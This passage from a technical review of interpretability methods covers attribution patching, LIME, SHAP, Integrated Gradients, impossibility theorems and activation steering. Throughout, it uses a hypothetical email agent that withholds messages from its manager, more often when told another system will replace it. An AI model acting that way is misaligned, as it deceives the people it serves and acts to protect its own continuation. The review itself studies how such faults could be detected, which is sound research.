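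The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, a net effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimated net effect is 0.01, and the component looks unimportant. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

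Even with both repairs, they use the estimates only to decide which components to check first. They make exact patches in order of estimated importance, then patch random groups of the remaining components to bound the size of any effect they missed. Gradient-based methods remain standard. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding circuits, includes them among its stable tools and describes them as needing little compute but relying on a local linear approximation.

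### Flat regions with sharp edges

Some responses inside language models barely change at first and then change a lot, the opposite of tanh from 0.5. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated an early-layer activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same, and measured how far the activations near the output moved. In six language models, rotation had little effect until it was large enough to take the activation off a plateau. Extrapolating from the slope on the plateau would predict almost no effect even for a large rotation.

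The distance to the edge of the plateau depends on the direction of the perturbation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built some directions from pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The plateau ended sooner along one of these directions than along an even mixture of two. Similarly, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that tiny changes to a steering vector can cause large and erratic swings in behaviour if they lie along certain directions. The length of a perturbation is therefore not enough to tell whether a gradient will predict its effect.

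An earlier study, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), moved activations gradually from one prompt's values to another's. The output stayed nearly constant within a region and changed sharply at its boundary, and most paths between two prompts crossed a single boundary. Boundaries were sharper in larger models. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that simple linear formulas describe the local responses of larger models better. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but they can both be true if larger models are closer to linear within a region and change more abruptly between regions.

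Researchers using attribution patching usually pick two prompts that lead to different answers, and such prompts tend to lie in different regions. Replacing the output of one small component shifts the model's activations much less than replacing a whole activation, so many patches may still stay inside the starting region, but researchers cannot tell which ones from the gradient at the starting point.

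### How much accuracy a correction adds

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on five families of language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The three tasks were naming the recipient in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", completing the year in which a war ended, and recalling facts. For each prompt, they made a second version by swapping the names or replacing one token at random. They then compared the estimates with exact patches.

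Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives results for attention heads, the units within a layer that move information from one position in the text to another.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
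| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the names task, Llama-3.1-8B behaves like tanh with a moderate patch. One correction removes more than half of the error, and shorter steps remove most of the rest. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error, while five steps bring it slightly below where it started.

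The results for facts are harder to explain. Five steps should shrink the limit on the remainder 25-fold. If the error had followed that limit, it would have dropped from 50.5% to about 2% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it hardly moved. The error also failed to fall for Pythia-410M on the names task, where Integrated Gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points along the path and 18.5% with 35. A finer path should reduce any error caused by smooth curvature, so the remaining error probably has another cause. The response may jump between the points where the methods sample it, or the gradient calculation may differ numerically from the exact patches. In either case, a method that is accurate on names may not be accurate on facts, even in the same model.

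The correction's main practical advantage is speed. Zhang and Wang estimate that running Integrated Gradients separately for every attention head in an 8-billion-parameter model would take one graphics processor about 25 days per task. A single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours in their larger models.

### Where the error arises, and how well the score detects it

Zhang and Wang conclude that the layers downstream of the patched component cause most of the error in a gradient estimate. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with only the neuron's curvature produced errors above 750%. An engineer therefore cannot tell whether an estimate is reliable by inspecting the component alone.

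For attention heads this is true almost by definition, because the patch replaces the head's output and all the nonlinear steps come after it. The evidence for neurons is less clear. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches made just before the activation function and 4% for patches made just after it. The downstream layers are the same in both cases, so the activation function itself seems to matter a good deal. Its curvature may be a poor predictor because the effect on the output also depends on how strongly later layers respond to that neuron.

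The reliability score takes the whole network into account, but it is an imperfect warning. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its error was above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates (its recall), but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad (its precision). Out of every 100 estimates, it would flag 40, of which about 14 would be bad, and miss about two bad ones among the other 60. So a low score is fairly good evidence that an estimate is usable, while a high score is mainly a reason to make the exact patch.

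In GPT-2, for instance, one attention head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.77, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.17 and ranks the head 27th. A high score correctly indicated a problem with this estimate, at 1.32, well above the threshold. The correction only partly fixes the problem, raising the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

The score also depends on the remainder being small. Zhang and Wang estimated the limit on the remainder by measuring curvature at three points along each patch. The actual remainder was within the estimated limit in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2, the exceptions were mostly in the first layer, where the curvature changes fastest.

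### Using a few exact patches to correct the rest

An exact patch measures the true effect of one component, which also gives the error of its estimate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use these errors to correct the estimates for components they have not patched. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so adding the same correction to every estimate can improve most of them. They patch a small sample of neurons, spread evenly from the lowest estimates to the highest, and add the sample's median error to the estimate for every neuron they don't patch. They use their remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

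In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The gain depends on a representative sample. Calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead wrongly treats them as typical of the rest. It raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the names task in Gemma-2-9B.

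Zhang and colleagues also measured each component's average error on some prompts and used it to correct the estimate of its average effect on other prompts from the same task. For facts, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models. For names, it increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect selection bias, because on each earlier prompt they had patched the components with the largest estimates, whose errors may not be typical.

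### A test that one model passed and another failed

Estimates that work in one model can fail in another even when the data and procedure are the same. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by substituting synonyms, swapping "left" and "right", naming absent objects, or deleting the text. They then estimated how much each layer contributed to the change in the predicted movement and checked some of the layers with exact patches.

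The estimates and the true effects had a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T N1.7, but for the other model, π0.5, the correlation was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The worst failures involved reversed directions. In four layers of π0.5, the gradient predicted a very small positive effect, but the exact patch had a much larger negative one. Reversed directions were not the whole problem, because leaving them out raised the correlation only to 0.10.

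Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may cause the sign reversals. They did not measure the response along the path, which would have helped to test this. Their result shows that a researcher who had validated attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 could not have relied on it for π0.5, so each new model needs its own sample of exact patches.

### What an accurate estimate leaves open

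Even if attribution patching had no error, it would give the same results as activation patching, which can also mislead. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined methods that search for the part of an activation whose replacement changes the output most in the desired direction. In a small language model reading a film review, replacing one such part of the activation just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing all of it. This is possible only if replacing the rest of the activation moves the answer back.

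Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the goal of the search, making it aim for the effect of the full replacement. The large effect was exact, but it came mainly from how the researchers had chosen the patch. They recommend comparing any such effect with the effect of replacing the whole activation.

The outcome Zhang and Wang measured, the probability of a single next token, is also narrow. An agent's decision can depend on thousands of tokens and on what its tools return. In the email example, an exact patch might show that one component makes the agent more likely to begin a plan to withhold a message, but the agent could still reconsider two steps later. Wulff and Cangelosi compared predicted movements with recorded demonstrations and did not have robots carry out the predictions, so their results do not show whether any altered instruction would have made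 a robot fail.

Single patches also leave out interactions between patches. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that, for small changes, the main part of an interaction depends on second derivatives, as does the quadratic error in a gradient's estimate of a single patch's effect.

Finally, all these calculations require δ, which researchers can obtain only from inputs they have. The company with the email agent therefore cannot calculate the estimate, the correction or the reliability score for a dangerous fault unless it has a realistic report of one, and if it had that report, it could simply run the agent on it.

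## What feature attributions say about nearby and distant inputs

The company with the email agent may care less about activations than about which parts of a message led the agent to withhold it, and whether the agent would have passed on a slightly different message. Feature attributions address the first question by scoring each part of the input. People often use the same scores to answer the second, which requires predicting how the agent would behave on inputs it has not received. How well the scores predict this depends on which inputs were used to compute them.

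### How LIME fits a simple model

LIME fits its linear formula to the model's outputs on copies of a text with random words deleted. For each copy, it randomly picks how many words to keep, then which ones. Before the final fit, it selects a fixed number of words that best account for the outputs, and only those words get scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. In one explanation, the influential words included "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the classifier's accuracy would not carry over to other texts. The explanation covered a single post, but the count of the word in the training data showed that the problem was general.

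"Local" has a looser meaning for tables of numbers. According to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), LIME draws its samples for such data from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, whichever row it is explaining. Only the weights on the samples make the explanation local, so with a large enough width σ the explanation describes the model's average behaviour across the dataset.

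### How SHAP averages over subsets

SHAP applies the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings. They add the features one at a time, record how much each addition changes the output, and average each feature's changes over every possible order.

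Suppose the email agent's instructions contain both the sentence about finishing on time and a notice that another system will replace it. The agent withholds a message in 2% of runs with neither, 5% with either one alone, and 20% with both. The sentence adds 3 points if it is added before the notice and 15 if it is added after, so its score is the average, 9. The notice also scores 9, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 18 points. But the sentence's score does not predict the effect of deleting or adding it. Deleting the sentence from the actual instructions would lower the rate by 15 points, and adding it to instructions with neither would raise the rate by 3.

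When features are added one at a time, the model still needs values for those not yet added. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the model's output over the values that the missing features tend to have given the known ones. Those averages are hard to estimate, so researchers usually take the missing values from other data as if the features were independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two procedures give the same scores only if the features are independent.

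SHAP can also be calculated with LIME's regression but different weights. For an input with ten features, SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy that lacks either one feature or nine, but only 0.0014 to a copy that lacks five. Nearly empty copies therefore get as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives copies less weight the further they are from the input.

### How Integrated Gradients sums slopes

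Integrated Gradients needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from the baseline to the input x, calculate the gradient of the model's output F at points along it, and average. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

The scores from integrated gradients add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input x and at the baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues found that computing gradients at 20 to 300 points between x′ and x was usually enough to get within 5% of the exact values.

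"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that has no visible signal and gives a network output near zero, such as a black image. For text, the paper uses word vectors that are all zero, which don't correspond to any actual text. The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. Integrated gradients, the paper's method, calculates a pixel's attribution by multiplying the difference between its value and its baseline value by an average gradient. With a black baseline, that difference is zero for every black pixel, so a pure black mole in a photograph of skin would get an attribution of zero even if the network's diagnosis depended on it.

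SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first number a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number ½. They call preferring one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

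They also argued that their method is the only one that meets a few reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to this claim, and give sets of requirements that only this method meets. The researcher still has to choose the baseline.

| Method | Inputs behind the scores | What the researcher chooses |
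|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input itself | Nothing further |
| LIME | Altered copies, with closer ones counting more | How to alter the input, how to measure distance, and the width σ |
| SHAP | Mixtures of the input and other data | The data that fill the gaps |
| Integrated Gradients | A straight line from the baseline to the input | The baseline |

These choices help explain why methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

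### Two models with the same attribution

The models f(x) = x and g(x) = x(3 − 2x) each have a single feature. Both output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 1, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the feature a score of 1 in both.

The score of 1 is the average slope between x = 0 and x = 1. It doesn't determine the slope at x = 1, so a user can't infer from a positive score that raising x further would raise the output. It would for f, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. But the slope of g falls from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input. Its output peaks at x = 0.75, so raising x above 1 lowers it. At x = 1.5, f is 1.5 and g is 0.

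A score of zero can mislead in the same way. Let h(x) be the larger of x and 1 − x. This model is identical to f for every x above ½, so its output rises just as fast near the input. But h outputs 1 at both the baseline and the input, so its feature gets a score of 0.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such pairs exist for almost any question about a model's behaviour near an input. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

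The core of the proof concerns a model whose output depends on only one feature. For such a model, the two properties require the feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the average output at the baseline. Changing the model's outputs where the baseline lies can give the feature any score, even if the outputs near the input stay the same. The score therefore does not reveal how the model behaves near the input.

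Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based on these scores can guarantee better results than random guessing, measured by adding the probability of being right about f to the probability of being right about g. Suppose a user sees a score of 1 and answers "the output rises" with probability p. The user is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score and answered "rises" with the same probability.

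The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class. A user who trusted positive scores would still usually be right if most models in use resembled f. Only experiments can show how often the scores mislead in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. One is recourse, working out whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result, such as a loan approval. The other is finding spurious features, such as checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. They also cite a published analysis of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The model h shows why that inference is unsafe.

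They tested both tasks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. To get the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The networks were small and trained in the ordinary way, so the poor results do not depend on contrived models like g. The experiments did not include language models.

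### Testing the premises

The theorem applies only when the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the score is 0.10 for f and −0.08 for g, and the signs correctly show that f rises and g falls. A nearby baseline therefore avoids the problem, but the score then describes only the interval from 0.9 to 1. SHAP normally uses the training data as its baseline, and some of those data will almost always lie further away.

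Completeness is the easiest property to give up. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider it too restrictive and show that if a method is complete and linear and gives unused features a score of zero, its scores must equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder due to curvature. For g, the gradient part is −1, which has the right sign, but completeness requires adding a remainder of 2, which changes the score to 1. If a model is nearly linear, the remainder is small and these methods agree with the gradient.

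Giving up completeness is not enough to distinguish f from g. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's alternative scores each feature by the model's average output when that feature is fixed and the others vary. With only one feature there is nothing to average over, so the score is the output, which is 1 for both f and g. A plain gradient, which isn't complete either, does differ between f and g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds for small enough changes, but it can fail for larger ones.

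Linearity is harder to reject. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score should depend on that feature's function. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep a version of this requirement.

The remaining premise is that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in the way the user is asking about near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and for them these methods recover the true effects. Training may make some models much more likely than others, which would help the user, but the experiments suggest that it does not help enough. Bilodeau and colleagues also found frequent errors in a very simple class, the curves axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution score and the slope at the input have opposite signs for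 between a quarter and half of these curves.

The formal result also assumes that features vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few possible values. That would include the number of deadline reminders in the email agent's instructions, but not a single sentence that is either present or absent. For a sentence like that, the company can just delete it and run the agent again.

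### Asking a specific question

Deleting the sentence is a small example of what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to define the task and then query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether varying one feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. Their formula gives five random queries a 92% chance of detecting such an effect and no chance of a false positive.

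The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features vary together. With ten features, a random query has about one chance in 10,000 of landing where the effect is visible, and a 90% chance of detecting it takes roughly 20,000 queries. These figures assume that each query returns the model's exact output. If the company had to estimate the email agent's rate of withholding from 1,000 runs per query, it would need 5,000 runs for one feature and about 20 million for ten.

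An attribution is still useful if it suggests which few features to query. In the newsgroup example, the score for "Posting" led Ribeiro and colleagues to count that word in the training data.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

A different approach is to restrict the class of models. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when an explanation adds to a user's knowledge. They take all the models in a class that make the same prediction at one input, then keep only those that also have the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less flexible as a group than the original group. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best model in a group can match randomly assigned labels.

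By this standard, a gradient is not informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. Any such model can be altered in a tiny region around the input to have any given gradient at the input, without changing the model anywhere else. Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't fix this, but the gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

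Such a limit on curvature determines how far from the original input the explanation is useful, as f and g show. The slope of both functions changes by at most 4 for each unit of x. A user who knows this, along with the output and slope at x = 1, can work out that f(1.5) is between 1 and 2 and that g(1.5) is between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the ranges are 0 to 4 for f and −2 to 2 for g, so they overlap and are too wide to be much use.

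SHAP draws on much more of the input space but has a similar weakness. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but, given enough data points, informative for trees of limited depth. They also offer a remedy for gradients that doesn't require a simple model, in which the developer states a radius around the input and guarantees a limit on how much the explanation changes within it.

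The definition is demanding because it assumes the user knows only the class of models, although a developer may know much more about a particular network. But it counts any reduction in flexibility, however small, as informative, so an informative explanation may still be of little practical help. The theorems cover particular classes and methods, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Günther and colleagues present the general claim that only simple functions have useful explanations at every point as an informal conjecture, and they prove a first version of it.

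### Checking an explanation against data

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider how an outsider could check a company's guarantee that an explanation holds within some region. They treat a local explanation as a region around an input and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. The auditor cannot run the model, and has to estimate how often the explanations fit badly from a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and the explanation for each.

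The amount of data an auditor needs to test every region's rule is roughly inversely proportional to the share of inputs that fall in the smallest region. If that region contains one input in a million, the auditor needs millions of inputs to get even a few from it.

Such small regions can be unavoidable. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other class. They prove that a linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. Their analysis covers LIME and gradients but not SHAP, which has no clear region or rule to check.

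The email company is in a better position than this auditor because it can run the agent on as many variants of a message as it likes. But that would not enlarge the region where an explanation holds. An explanation that holds for one real message in a billion will almost never apply to the next message that arrives, even if it is perfectly accurate.

A simple rule also fits a wide neighbourhood less closely than a narrow one. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, studied methods that fit local rules to a limited set of real data. Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, so each rule depends on more of the data and its accuracy carries over better to new inputs. Their experiments on standard datasets confirmed that the gap in accuracy between the data used to fit the rules and new data shrinks as neighbourhoods widen. The best width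 differs between models because it depends on how quickly a model's behaviour changes across inputs.

### Measuring the response along a whole range

Researchers can also vary one property over a wide range and record the output at each step. Penzel and Denzler (2025) do this for image classifiers in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. They give an image-editing model an instruction, such as to darken an animal's fur, increase the instruction's strength step by step, and run the classifier on each version of the picture.

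Their score is the average steepness of the response, ignoring its direction. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. To check that the score is not noise, they shuffle the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled data produce a score at least as high.

Penzel and Denzler illustrate the advantage with a classifier that estimates age. As a young person's hair changes from brown to grey, the classifier may start to predict an older person, but it may predict a young person again once the hair is fully white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown and white hair would show no effect. Similarly, the model g outputs 0 at both 0 and 1.5 but rises to 1.125 in between, and its average steepness over that range is 1.5.

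In their first experiment, they trained one classifier on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. The classifier trained on dark cats was right on 94% of test pictures with the same colours and 46% of those with the colours swapped. Darkening the fur in a picture of a dog changed the predicted animal for both biased classifiers but not for the ordinary one. Yet the fur-colour scores were nearly the same: 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. The response curves separated the classifiers much better than the scores did, because the curves showed where each prediction changed.

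The scores were more useful in a test on skin lesions. Some photographs of lesions contain colourful patches, which are much more common in pictures of harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended such patches into pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer. For one type of network, the average score was 0.0053 after training on data with this bias and 0.0006 after training on data without patches. As the patches appeared, the biased network's prediction changed, on average, from melanoma to harmless.

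Another experiment tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on photographs of toy animals rotated on a turntable. The match with the correct name was best when the animal stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. A slope measured at one angle would not have revealed this repeating pattern.

The email company could similarly move the deadline in the agent's instructions in steps, from a year away to an hour away, and measure the rate of withholding at each step. If the rate jumped when the deadline was less than a day away, the curve would show it, whereas a comparison of twelve months with eleven would not. But the company must already suspect that deadlines matter, since the method tests only properties that the researcher names. Penzel and Denzler also report that the editing model sometimes failed to make the intended change, so someone has to inspect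 the edited inputs. Each curve describes only one property of one input, up to the last value tested.

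## Edits that put a model in states it would not reach by itself

LIME explains a model's output on a text by running the model on copies with random words removed. Some copies lack half their words, and people rarely write text like that. Steering can also push a model's activations to values that no prompt would produce.

### Large changes and unnatural changes

The support of a model's inputs is the range of inputs that occur in use. The support of its activations at one layer is the set of vectors those inputs produce there. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the support for the kind of input the researcher wants to imitate.

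In Grant and colleagues' simplest example, an activation has two numbers, and its natural values fill a disc. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and is centred at (0, 0). A researcher takes the activation (0, 1) and replaces its first number with the first number of (1, 0). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc, although each number is ordinary by itself. Grant and colleagues prove that enough replacements of this kind will always produce an activation outside the set of natural values, unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

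The disc also shows that the size of a change does not determine whether its result is natural. The longest possible move within the disc, from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), ends in a natural state, while a move a twentieth as long, from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), ends outside the disc. Similarly, replacing one real email with another may change every word and still give the email agent a familiar kind of input. Swapping the sender and the recipient changes only a few words but could produce a message the manager would never receive.

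### Inputs with missing or shuffled parts

To explain a model's output on an image, LIME covers some segments with grey, black or a blur. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, argue that covering segments with grey shows only how the model reacts to grey patches. Training gave the model no reason to respond sensibly to such images. Attackers can exploit this, for instance by building a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on the altered copies.

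Shuffling avoids blanks by filling each gap with a value from another example, as SHAP usually does. But it breaks the relationships between features. In a table of job applicants, it could create a 19-year-old with 30 years of experience, which is impossible even though each value is ordinary.

POMELO keeps LIME's linear formula but fits it to realistic images from a generative model. One version uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers z and can convert the list back exactly. The method mixes z with a randomly drawn list z*:

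z̃ = (1 − λ)z + λz*

The method then converts z̃ into a new image. The mixing weights λ vary randomly around 0.5 and control how far the new image is from the original. Since every segment may change, the method records how much each one changed, whereas LIME records only whether each segment is present.

Ademi and colleagues want the new images to be realistic, varied and close to the original, but more varied images are usually less close to it. The method also needs the model's training data or similar data.

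Realism has another drawback, because a generative model tends to change correlated features together. Suppose most photographs of horses in the data carry a copyright tag. Realistic variants will usually contain both the horse and the tag, or neither, so they give little evidence about which one the classifier uses. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car would be less realistic but more informative.

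### Activations that no input produces

Grant and colleagues tested three common ways of editing activations. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than samples of natural activations differed from each other. They also cite experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

An edit can produce activations that natural inputs would not. For many claims, this doesn't matter if the difference has no effect on the rest of the network. For example, if W is the next layer's weight matrix and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h changes nothing downstream. If the difference does affect later layers, the edit may activate a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

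Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which an edit produces the expected answer through a mechanism that natural inputs never use. Its three units output zero unless their input is positive, and a positive total means class A. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B state changes the answer to class A by raising the total from 0 to 0.5, but all of that increase comes from the third unit. A researcher who saw only the answer would wrongly conclude that the edit had reproduced the usual mechanism.

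In a longer version of the circuit, the same edited state produces class A until a number supplied by the context exceeds 0.75, then class C. Natural states never produce class C while that number is below 1. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change because an edit that looks safe in one context alters behaviour in another.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, includes an automatic check for divergence. It measures how far a patched activation a is from the average natural activation μ, relative to the natural variation Σ:

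D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the library flags a patch if D exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise. Both thresholds are questionable. If natural activations vary independently in 100 dimensions, a typical one has a D of about 10, so the check would flag nearly all of them. And a patch that has little effect in one context could still change the model's behaviour in another.

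Some evidence suggests that edits extrapolate better when they keep activations close to natural ones. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues used some of the classes to search for the directions that encode a variable, then tested those directions on the other classes. Directions that kept edited activations closer to natural ones worked better on the new classes, and this closeness accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. They caution that staying close to natural activations reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

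### What happens as steering gets stronger

Steering replaces each activation h with h + αv, where v usually comes from comparing examples with and without some trait. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived how the strength α affects a simplified language model and checked the results on eleven real ones.

In their theory, the probability of words related to the trait follows an S-shaped curve, with little change at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau. The cost is an increase in cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Near α = 0, this increase is approximately

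½Vα²

V measures how unevenly the vector favours different next words. The formula has no term proportional to α because a fully trained model already predicts its training data as well as it can, so its loss is at a minimum, where the slope is zero. An estimate based only on the gradient at α = 0 would therefore be that steering does not increase the loss at any strength. At high strengths, the quadratic formula overestimates the increase, because the actual loss levels off.

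It levels off because the network rescales its activations to a standard size before producing an output. Suppose v is as long as h and perpendicular to it. The sum h + αv points 45 degrees away from v at α = 1, but only about 6 degrees away at α = 10. In the limit, the output depends only on v, not on the prompt. With a vector for joy as v, the most likely next words at α = 200 included "happiness" and "laughter".

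Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20, and had another model score the responses from 0 to 100. As the strength increased, expression of the target behaviour rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with a written instruction to adopt the behaviour. Relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received instructions. These averages include strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so they understate how well steering works at its best.

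The fall in trait expression may not contradict the S-shaped curve, because the two studies measured different things. The curve describes the total probability of related words, while trait expression was scored by a judge, which may find no trait in incoherent text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also saw departures from the S shape in real models when punctuation became the most likely output.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar collapse in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. At strengths of 3 and 5, some responses consisted of repeated markers or almost no text. One behavioural score was low both for weak steering, which did little, and for strong steering, which destroyed the output. The paper does not claim a sharp transition or a best strength for all models. Strengths from different studies are not directly comparable because the studies use vectors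 of different lengths.

A collapse can also look like a strong effect. If steering made the email agent write only repeated symbols, it would never pass on a message, and researchers would record a withholding rate of 100%. They could mistake this for a response to deadline pressure unless they also checked whether the agent could still do its job.

### Straight lines and curved paths

Part of the problem may be that steering moves activations in a straight line while natural activations lie on a curved surface. This kind of curvature is different from a changing slope. If natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along a tangent ends 0.005 outside the circle. A step of 1, which is ten times longer, ends 0.41 outside, about 80 times further from the circle.

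In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) designed a steering method that follows a curved path fitted to natural activations. On synthetic data, when the surface was strongly curved, its deviations were about a third as large as those of straight-line steering. It also did better on most traits in two small language models.

The evidence that real activation spaces are curved is weaker. Researchers trained networks to compress activations and rebuild them, then divided the shortest path between two points in the rebuilt space by the straight-line distance between their compressed versions. Ratios far from 1 were common, and the researchers took this as evidence of curvature. But a network that tripled every distance would give a ratio of 3 even if the space were flat.

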